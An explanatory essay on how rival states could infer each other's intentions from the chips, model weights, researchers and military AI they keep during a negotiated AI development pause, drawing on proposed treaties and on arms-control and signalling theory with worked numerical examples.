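# How Rivals Interpret the Capabilities Each Side Keeps During a Negotiated Pause in AI Development

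## What do the parties to an AI pause keep, and why is it hard to read?

Developers train a modern AI system by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers until the system does its tasks well. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model without training it again. Compute means both the chips and data centres that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. A negotiated pause is an agreement between rivals to stop specified parts of AI development for a period. Each party stops on condition that the other does, so throughout the pause each has to keep judging whether the other has really stopped.

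No pause of this kind exists between states as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their November summit brought pledges of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

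Companies have also paused work on their own, without a negotiated agreement, and this shows the same problem on a smaller scale. On 30 November Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic kept most of what it needs for that training. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), while dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to making them safe and secure.

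A retained capability is anything a party keeps during a pause that would help it resume development or use force. The fullest accounts of what states would keep come from two designs that no government has adopted. The first is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the treaty's text article by article. The second is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that its writers offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, released it in July 2026 and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

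### What remains when the work stops

A party may keep its chips or staff simply because the agreement allows it to use them. It may also keep a capability as a hedge, or insurance, in case the other side cheats or the agreement collapses. Or it may be preparing a breakout, which means resuming forbidden development, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage.

| What a party keeps | Permitted use | Use as insurance | Use in a breakout |
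|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Running existing AI services and ordinary computing | Spare capacity for a quick restart | A forbidden training run |
| Model weights | Running and studying old models | A starting point that saves years of retraining | Further training of an old model into a forbidden one |
| Models in commercial use | Serving customers | Revenue and working teams that survive the pause | Writing code and running experiments for a successor |
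| Researchers and algorithms | Work on medicine, robotics and other narrow applications | A team that can return to its old work | Methods that reach the same ability with fewer chips |
| Safety research | Testing models and learning to control them | Knowledge of how to resume without an accident | Capability work under a safety label |
| Deployed military AI | Running existing defence systems | Deterring a rival that cheats | Closed sites for secret work, and force to protect a lead |

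In each row, the object is the same and only the owner's purpose differs. An observer who has found the chips still has to learn what they are for.

Chips are the easiest item to count. Scher and colleagues measure them in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They think sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably track sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. How the chips are used is harder to check than how many there are. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that reach 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the standard measure of training size). This limit is below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 methods, so crossing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence. They calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000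 in 2025, would take two years to reach it. By the same arithmetic, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, kept open to serve customers, could reach it in about three hours.

Model weights are files that can be copied. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and they expect many of these to be in public hands before any agreement takes effect. They try to prevent people from making large modifications to these models, which takes chips, but not from running them.

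When MIRI's team drafted its text in August 2025, it judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one) to bring superintelligence much closer. It also warned that ruling out dangerous inference is much harder than ruling out new training. The first judgement is now dated. Business Standard reported that Anthropic, along with its delay, introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a frontier model, during which it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Anthropic would have little reason to forgo such use if it expected no benefit from it. If a finished model can do some of the research for its successor, a rival could also use its customer-service data centre for AI research whenever it wanted.

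Each party also keeps its researchers' knowledge, which has no physical location to inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier work, and they cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone accounts for a reduction of about 7.2 times. At the threefold rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would, in a little over four years, take less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which the MIRI design requires neither approval nor monitoring. A party could therefore leave its chips idle, comply with every limit on training size, and still gain an advantage if its researchers kept improving algorithms.

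Safety research has the strongest claim to continue, since most advocates want a pause to give it time. But it uses the same people and machines as capability research. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body exempt safety evaluations from the rules, even above the prohibited training size, if inspectors supervise them. The Anthropic engineers who moved to safety teams in November kept their knowledge of capability research and could move back.

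Military systems are the least visible of the capabilities each side keeps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that President Trump and President Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both sides keep to it, it covers who makes decisions and doesn't require either side to give up any systems. The VOA report also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who describes Chinese efforts to use AI to decide faster than an adversary can. A pause on training would not restrict those efforts. Because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse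 foreign inspectors, Scher and colleagues allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but they concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if parties see it as unfair.

### What two proposals stop and what they leave running

The MIRI draft mainly limits the size of training runs. Its parties would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, so that nobody could use an existing system as a shortcut. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance reporting and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

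Because better algorithms would erode these limits, the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Existing chatbots stay in use, and work continues on drug discovery, climate models, self-driving cars and other narrow applications. Owners keep their chips, but any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. Factories continue to make new chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, which would lengthen breakout time (how long a party would need, from what it has kept, to reach the forbidden capability), but decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful services.

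Under one clause in their treaty text, development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." Nobody therefore has to investigate why a state ran a forbidden training job. The clause is useful once someone has found a violation, but it doesn't help parties interpret a lawful stock of chips, which is where the ambiguity lies.

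Plan A permits much more development. The United States and China sign in 2029, take joint control of the chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that both can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, existing companies keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its makers intend. The pause lasts until about 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan notes that it can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

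Compute keeps growing during the pause. In Rodriguez and Cox's version, the population of expert-level AIs doubles once or twice a year, and a trading scheme for compute caps economic growth at one doubling a year. Even at one doubling a year, there would be 32 times as many AI workers after five years. Specialists call this accumulated compute a compute overhang because it would speed up development if the pause ended. MIRI's team saw the same danger, so its treaty lets the governing council limit yearly chip production to replacement and modest expansion.

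The same observation would mean different things under the two designs. A vast new data centre would be alarming under MIRI's rules but routine under Plan A's. A thousand expert-level AIs researching the inner structure of neural networks would be illegal under MIRI's rules, but such research would be the purpose of Plan A. An auditor under Plan A would have to tell from the content of the AIs' work whether they were studying how to control a stronger system or how to build one.

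Readers disagree about how far Plan A restrains knowledge. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader objected that limits on giant data centres would fail if researchers could still publish a far more efficient learning method. Another called this overstated, because the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The first reader's alternative was for Chinese and American officials to sit in each other's laboratories and keep discoveries from the public. Both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Openness between rivals can therefore reduce suspicion about hardware while giving each of them the means of a breakout. I think this is the most serious problem in the exchange, and nobody there solved it.

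Neither design is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and Plan A gives something like its proposal a 5–20% chance.

### The security dilemma

This kind of suspicion can arise even when neither party intends to cheat. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which argues that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and that they respond. Suppose one party to a pause fears that the other will cheat, so it leaves a quarter of its data-centre capacity idle and keeps its old training team together in case it has to restart quickly. The other party's analysts see the idle chips and the intact team but not the fear behind them, and they recommend the same precautions at home. The first party then takes those precautions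 as proof that it was right to worry.

In game theory, a party's private aims and fears are called its type, which the other side can only infer. A government may mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one and arm against it, which frightens the rival more. Or it may mistake an aggressive rival for a frightened one, trust it, and lose the time in which it could have prevented a breakout. Guarding against either mistake makes the other more likely. Matching every reserve the rival keeps protects against an aggressive rival but provokes a frightened one, while patience avoids that provocation but leaves the government exposed to an aggressive rival.

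A government can make two narrower errors about compliance. It can raise a false alarm, mistaking compliance for cheating, or it can miss a violation. Even if it avoids both, it can still misjudge its rival, because a state that obeys every rule today may be waiting for a good moment to leave the agreement.

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. When attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, a state that wants only to be safe has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and buy them early. When they look different, a peaceful state can visibly choose defensive weapons, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. A pause on AI is probably close to the worst case on both conditions. Idle chips look the same whatever their owner intends.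 The people who propose these pauses assume that the first party to build superintelligence could dominate the other, which would make moving first very advantageous, but no one has been able to test that assumption. If the lead were worth less, each side could more safely wait for better evidence. A party might also try to prove its good faith with a costly signal, an act that a party with different intentions would lose too much by imitating.

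### Distinguishability and integration

Jervis compared weapons with other weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared technologies with both military and civilian uses, and asked which of them states have managed to control by treaty. They described each technology along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. In a pause, the relevant distinction is between permitted and forbidden use, but the same reasoning applies. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four features: the technology's physical properties, how separate civilian and military development are, whether the two uses produce different patterns of deployment, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. The lower the distinguishability, the more information a rival needs to rule out cheating.

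Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors would see besides what they came to inspect. A visit to an isolated missile base reveals little about the rest of an army, whereas a visit to a drone factory may expose trade secrets and the production base for other weapons. States therefore face a tradeoff, because more access helps detect cheating but also discloses secrets.

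Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 arms technologies into these categories. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Indistinguishable, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspection |
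| Distinguishable, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with inspection absent or restricted |
| Indistinguishable, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | Almost no agreements |

They call the last row a dead zone. Its one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Rockets are the best evidence for the theory because the technology and the two superpowers stayed the same while the result changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The Americans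 dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better reconnaissance satellites and the wish to avoid another Cuban missile crisis also helped. But Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence analysts attributed their new confidence to the physical differences between the rockets.

Peaceful and military uses of space technology were hard to tell apart. During the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans answered that they would never use the shuttle as a weapon. They may well have meant it, but they could not find a way for the Soviets to verify it. A government that kept 100,000 chips for its hospitals and banks during an AI pause would have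 much the same trouble proving that it wasn't using them to develop AI.

This evidence is limited because one category has only two episodes and another only five, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters alongside politics. More important for a pause, they left out technologies that merely support weapons and components such as microprocessors, which include AI chips. By their account, most of the excluded technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and no treaties limit them, but states also had less to gain from limiting them. When Vaynman and Volpe conclude that military AI belongs in the dead zone, they are extending the pattern beyond their data. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, as the Shenzhen understanding on human control does, and they accept that a state could then respond only after the harm.

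### A training cluster, a missile silo and a fermenter

A missile silo is about as easy to interpret as a military object can be. It has one use, it sits apart from civilian life, and satellites can count it. Nobody converts a silo to commercial use and back within a week. Its owner's motive is still unclear, because a missile meant to deter an attack looks the same as one meant for a first strike. Arms controllers could accept this ambiguity because they only needed to agree on numbers.

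A fermenter, the steel tank in which manufacturers grow microorganisms, is close to the opposite. The same tank can produce a vaccine or a biological weapon, the organisms are microscopic, and industry uses these tanks everywhere. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about a weapons programme by counting tanks, and examining them would open a country's pharmaceutical firms to its competitors.

A large training cluster resembles the silo in some ways and the fermenter in others. Like the silo, it is visible, because of its buildings and power consumption. Its chips also come from a handful of companies, whereas fermentation tanks have many suppliers. Like the fermenter, it can be switched between uses, since training and inference run on the same chips and changing from one to the other mostly requires new software and cabling. The connections between chips offer one physical clue, because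 training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections than inference does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that slow cables could confine a cluster to inference, though new algorithms might remove this difference. Integration is also high, because the chips serve banks, hospitals, software firms and intelligence agencies, and an inspector who wants to know what the chips are calculating comes close to all of these users' business.

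The nearest precedent may be the uranium enrichment plant, which can use the same machines to make reactor fuel or bomb material. A US official observed in 1967 that governments could often locate such plants unaided, but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. States accepted inspectors because nuclear technology has few uses and inspections reveal little about anything else. AI chips lack that advantage, and MIRI's team tries to create it by asking parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers. The history of rockets gives this approach some support, because a change in how states built and deployed them let others tell what they were for.

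Separate buildings don't help an inspector verify what model weights and know-how a state keeps. A state can show an inspector a hall of switched-off chips, but it has no comparable way to show that it holds no further copy of a model or that its researchers have stopped thinking about the next model.

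## When does keeping or giving up a capability reveal intent?

A rival has to infer the purpose of a state's chips from the state's behaviour, because counting the chips does not reveal it. According to signalling theory, the part of game theory that deals with such inferences, an act reveals a party's type (its private aims and fears) only if parties of other types would be less likely to act the same way.

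### Words, signals and indices

A state that means to comply with a pause will announce that its idle data centres are there to serve hospitals and banks. A state planning a breakout will say the same, because the announcement requires no sacrifice and may persuade others to watch the state less closely. The rival therefore learns nothing from such statements, which game theorists call cheap talk.

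Cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty or reward, can convey information under some conditions. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces this research to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that such statements can be more precise when the interests of speaker and listener are closer. Two governments that both fear losing control of an AI system could therefore believe each other's warnings about an accident but discount each other's promises about who will lead the field after the pause.

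A threat can also reveal intent even when making it requires no sacrifice. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that threatening is dangerous because it changes how others judge a government's intentions, so a government that knows this and threatens anyway is probably prepared to follow through. For this reason, "We will restart training if you exceed the limit" is easier to believe than "We will never restart training", which a government planning to violate the pause has every reason to say.

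In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices. Signals are statements or acts whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest party can. Indices are behaviour that observers treat as evidence because they believe it is inherently linked to a state's capabilities or intentions. For example, a declaration that a cluster is idle is a signal, while the cluster's electricity consumption is an index.

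A violator can also manipulate indices. If it knows its rival watches power lines, it can keep one site idle and train at another. Electricity consumption is good evidence of whether chips are running now, but weak evidence of what their owner will do next year.

### Three owners of the same spare chips

Suppose that a party to a pause holds a stock of spare chips and can either keep them or hand them over for destruction. If it hands them over, its rival believes that it is peaceful, and being believed is worth 3 to it, on some common scale of value. The party may be one of three types:

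- A peaceful state values the chips at 2, for ordinary computing.
- A frightened state is just as peaceful but values them at 4, because it wants insurance in case the rival cheats.
- A planned violator values them at 5, because it means to use them in a breakout.

The peaceful state gives its chips up, since 3 is more than 2. The frightened state and the violator both keep theirs.

The rival cannot see these values being weighed, only the result. Bayes' rule tells it how far to change its mind. For each type, it multiplies the probability it started with by the probability that this type would do what it has just seen, and then divides the violator's figure by the total. If the three types are equally likely at the start, the calculation for a state that keeps its chips is:

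P(violator, given that it keeps) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/2

The rival's probability that the owner is a violator has risen from one third to one half. If the owner is the frightened state, the rival now suspects it more than before, even though the rival reasoned correctly. The frightened state cannot remove this added suspicion by explaining itself, because a violator would give the same explanation.

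The result depends on how much the rival's trust is worth. The next table repeats the example with four different values.

| Value of being believed | Who gives up the chips | Chance that a keeper is a violator | Chance that a state that gives up its chips is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 1/3 | No such state |
| 3 | Peaceful state | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4.5 | Peaceful and frightened states | 1 | 0 |
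| 6 | All three | No such state | 1/3 |

When trust is worth only 1, every type keeps its chips, so the rival learns nothing from seeing them kept, even if the stockpile looks alarming, and its estimate stays at one third. When trust is worth 6, every type gives up its chips. The rival again learns nothing about intentions, but it is somewhat safer because the chips are gone. Game theorists call an outcome "pooling" when all types act the same way and "separating" when different types act differently.

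The frightened state is the hardest for the rival to interpret because it keeps its chips, as the violator does. Anything that reassures it makes keeping chips clearer evidence of intent. If it had some other form of insurance and so valued its chips at 2.5, it would give them up for trust worth 3, and only the violator would keep its chips. A scare has the opposite effect. If even the peaceful state comes to value its chips at more than 3, all three types keep them, and an observer should infer less from that choice.

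An analyst's conclusion also depends on their starting beliefs. An analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is a violator, and splits the rest evenly between the two peaceful types, should raise that estimate to about 18% after seeing the rival keep its chips. A colleague who starts at 60% should move to 75%. Both have applied the rule correctly to the same fact, but they still disagree about whether to trust the rival.

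A real government would have to estimate the 2, the 4 and the 5 as well, and would probably argue about them at length. The example shows that it needs to know both how much the chips are worth to a violator and how much a frightened but honest state would want them.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) places this idea in the history of American security promises. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) later distinguished tying hands from a second method, sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, usually by making a public promise that voters will punish him for abandoning. He sinks costs when he spends money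 at once on something such as mobilising troops and cannot recover it whatever he does next.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The first result holds because a resolved leader doesn't intend to retreat, so he loses nothing by making retreat more damaging to himself. He will therefore make it as damaging as he can, and a half-hearted commitment looks like weakness. Fearon noted that real crises do not always follow this logic.

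One reason may be that most real acts have more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. When his model included both effects, bluffing became possible. A reserve of chips and engineers that a state keeps for a quick restart similarly does two things. Its monthly cost may show the rival that the state is serious about punishing cheating, but the reserve also makes the state's own breakout faster.

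Fearon's two signals differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on its later conduct. These two properties allow four combinations, and Quek (2020) noted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that scholars had studied only two. Quek added installment costs, which a state will bear in future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears now but can recover by keeping its word. The cost of building a foreign nuclear base, for example, is sunk, while the cost of maintaining it comes in installments. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four mechanisms to AI.

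| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples from AI | What it would cost a planned violator in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | Reputation, if anyone is still able to punish it |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities | The same money as an honest state |
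| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting tools for chips in data centres | The same money, plus a higher risk of detection |
| Reducible costs | Now, with recovery if it keeps its word | More interpretable models, work on AI investment standards | Whatever it fails to recover |

The last column extends CSET's categories to a pause; CSET's own case studies concern military AI, democratic values in AI, and companies releasing language models. The column suggests that a signal's price is often irrelevant. A testing facility may cost a billion dollars, but building one doesn't distinguish a violator from a complier if both would pay for it just as readily. A chip-accounting tool costs far less, but the rival may learn more from it because it leaves records that a violator would find hard to fake. Jervis calls this kind of evidence an index.

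CSET also warns that not every signal is intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. When an AI company moves engineers from capability research to safety work, a foreign ministry may mistake a commercial decision for a national one. CSET notes the same tradeoff between openness and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe found in arms control.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

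Leaders in Fearon's theory usually want a rival to believe that they will fight, but parties to a pause mostly want a rival to believe that they won't. Kydd built a theory for this case in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In this theory, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of its partner, an untrustworthy state prefers taking advantage, and neither can be sure which kind it faces.

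A hypothetical example shows how distrust alone can end cooperation. Suppose a trustworthy state gets 4 if both sides keep to the pause, 3 if it cheats alone, 2 if both resume development, and 0 if it keeps to the pause while the other side cheats. Let *t* be the probability that the other side will comply. Complying is worth 4*t*, and cheating is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), so the state should comply only if *t* is at least two thirds. In the example of the spare chips, the rival began with *t* at exactly two thirds, since two of the three types were peaceful. After it saw that the chips had been kept, *t* fell to one half, and the rival would then do better to resume development, even though it also preferred a mutual pause.

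Kydd found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Giving something up exposes a trustworthy state to exploitation, but it deprives an untrustworthy state of an opportunity it wanted to use. The concession therefore has to be large enough to deter an untrustworthy state from making it, but small enough that a trustworthy state will accept the risk. Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by 500,000 troops.

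Such gestures may be hard to find. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that earlier models made reassurance look too easy, and identifies three obstacles that hinder reassurance more than threats.

Growing power is one of them. A state that expects to become stronger has good reason to behave well until then, whatever its aims. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid opposition while it grew, so they could learn little from its good behaviour. A threat from a rising state is easier to believe, because the state will only become more willing to fight. A pause that truly froze both sides' power would remove much of this difficulty. MIRI's draft treaty comes closer to such a freeze than Plan A does.

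Reassurance also tends to hurt honest states. A leader can commit to a threat by making it damaging to back down, which does him no harm if he is certain to follow through. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces is weaker against everyone, including states outside the bargain. In an AI pause, a government that destroyed its spare chips to reassure one rival would have fewer left if a country outside the agreement began racing to develop AI. Peaceful states will therefore offer smaller gestures than they otherwise would, and violators can copy small gestures while giving up little.

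The final obstacle is that one act may serve several purposes. China's claims in the South China Sea could concern natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry about some of these and hardly care about others. A state with hostile aims will attribute its conduct to whichever motive worries its rival least, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its early expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A government that keeps a large cluster will say it needs it for economic growth, and its rival cannot refute this by pointing out that the cluster would also help in a breakout.

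Yoder doubts that voters would enforce a hand-tying promise, which might otherwise avoid these problems. Voters tend to punish leaders for looking weak, and many would not mind if their government gained by breaking a promise to an adversary. Allies might mind more, provided they had other partners to turn to.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a harder case, in which a state could gain enormously by deceiving its rival. The state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning the lasting ability to get its way over everyone else. An aggressive state would use this advantage to endanger its rival's survival, but a restrained one would not. The state sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war before the advantage arrives.

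Sunk costs fail completely as signals of restraint in this model. Suppose a preventive war costs each side 4, and domination is worth 10 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state will accept a cost of up to 4 for a signal that prevents the war, because a higher cost would be worse than the war itself. An aggressive state will accept up to 14, because the signal both prevents the war and lets it dominate. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from sending the signal would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail in the same way.

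Signals that bind a state can still work without revealing what kind of state it is. If the aggressive state would lose 10 or more by breaking its word, it prefers to keep it. Both types then send the signal and comply, so the rival is safe even though it never learns which type it faced. The same holds for a large enough reducible cost. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that a state might house many of its chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked. They call the idea speculative and concede that an advantage this large might far exceed any cost a government would accept today.

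Giving up chips can still signal peaceful intent despite that result. In the model, money is worth the same to both types of state, but chips are worth more to a violator because it needs them for its breakout. Surrendering chips therefore hurts a violator more than it hurts a peaceful state, which is the condition for a credible signal. The condition fails if the violator has a hidden substitute, because it then loses only the chips' monetary value.

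Suppose that, in the example of the three owners, being believed is worth 5.5 to the violator, because it has a secret site and wants time to use it, and still worth 3 to the other two types. The violator and the peaceful state now both give up their declared chips, and only the frightened state keeps its stock. A rival that trusts the states that disarmed and suspects the one that didn't would be wrong about both the violator and the frightened state. If the rival worked this out, it would stop rewarding states for giving up chips, and the peaceful state would then have no reason to do so.

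Patell and Guest's most pessimistic results also assume that one state will certainly gain a decisive advantage. A rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the other state is on course to get it, needs much less reassurance to refrain from war. Nobody knows how much a state would gain from a breakout, so nobody can say how closely a real pause would resemble the model.

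### Loosening a limit to see what a rival does

A state can test a rival's intentions instead of waiting for the rival to signal them. Economists call this screening. The state offers a choice that hostile and benign rivals will respond to differently. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) applies the idea to a declining power that withdraws from a region. Good behaviour under heavy pressure is weak evidence of a rising state's intentions, because a hostile state would behave well too. Once the pressure is gone, a hostile state is more likely to try to change the region's order, so continued cooperation is better evidence. The declining power can then contain a hostile state fully and avoid needless conflict with a benign one. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, cites Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere and its improved relations with the United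 States.

During a pause, a state could relax inspections of medium-sized training runs and watch how its rival responds. Suppose it initially thinks there is a one-third chance that the rival plans to violate the pause. Under strict inspections, even a rival with such plans would comply, so another year without detected violations doesn't change the estimate. Under looser inspections, suppose a rival planning to violate the pause is 60% likely to cheat. If the state is sure to detect cheating, a year without detected violations lowers its estimate from 33% to about 17%. If it would detect only half of all violations, the estimate falls to about 26%.

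In this example, the test risks a 20% chance of a forbidden training run. With the weaker detection, half of such runs would go unnoticed. Britain could make concessions in the Americas and still have the world's largest navy if it turned out to be wrong. But a forbidden run leaves behind model weights that the violator can copy and hide, so the other side cannot undo the mistake by restoring the old rules.

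A smaller test would be safer, but the state might not learn much from it. A violator planning one decisive breakout has no reason to risk exposure over a minor training run, so it would pass the test. Only a large temptation would draw it out, so for an AI pause, the only informative tests may be too risky for any sensible government to run. An exception might be a limit that a violator would want to breach early and could not breach unseen, such as a cap on visible construction.

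Screening can also work in the opposite direction. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) showed that a declining state can use limited containment, meaning moderate opposition short of war, to reduce a rising state's incentive to cooperate dishonestly. Because the rising state faces some containment however well it behaves, good behaviour earns a smaller reward, and a hostile state has less reason to fake it.

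The example of the violator with a secret site shows how this could help in a pause. Suppose the rival keeps a modest reserve whatever the other side does, and this lowers the value of being believed by 0.75 for both the violator and the peaceful state. The violator now gets 4.75 from giving up its chips, which is less than the 5 they are worth to it, so it keeps them. The peaceful state gets 2.25, which is still more than 2, so it gives its chips up, and doing so is once again proof of peaceful intent. This works only if the reserve is within a narrow range. With a reduction of less than 0.5, the violator would still give up its chips, and with one of more than 1, the peaceful state would keep its own.

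So a hedge can make the other side's conduct easier to read, which is a reason to let both parties keep something. This calculation assumes that the hedge frightens no one. If the peaceful state sees the reserve as preparation for a breakout and begins to value its own chips at 3, it will keep them, and the benefit disappears. Schram and Yoder similarly argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that the option of limited conflict can help adversaries give credible assurances. For a pause, that might favour modest penalties for small breaches over an agreement whose only sanction is collapse.

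### Can a state know another's intentions at all?

Some scholars think that trying to infer intent from capabilities is unlikely to succeed. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute between offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, and theorists who think a benign state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be credible without being too risky.

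Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, defends the pessimistic view. He argues that outsiders cannot observe leaders' intentions, and that leaders have reasons to conceal them. What outsiders can observe, such as a state's institutions or weapons, is usually consistent with more than one aim. He concludes that great powers can hardly ever be confident that another great power is benign. Keeping the spare chips is also consistent with more than one aim, since two of the three types keep them.

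Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that declining states start wars because they cannot know how a rising neighbour will behave once it is stronger. Even perfect knowledge of the neighbour's present aims would not remove this uncertainty, because its leaders may be replaced or may come to want more as they become able to take it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive is below the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated.

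If the rival would lose 4 from the war and 40 from domination, for instance, it can tolerate a 10% chance of a change of heart. At 3% a year, the cumulative risk passes 10% in the fourth year, even if the state has honoured every promise. A rival loses much less by abandoning a pause than by starting a war, so it will abandon a pause on less suspicion. If it would lose only 1 by leaving the agreement, the threshold drops to 2.5%, and the same 3% risk exceeds that within the first year. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that reassurance given when the parties sign a pause would not last and that they would have to renew it. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as one way to do so.

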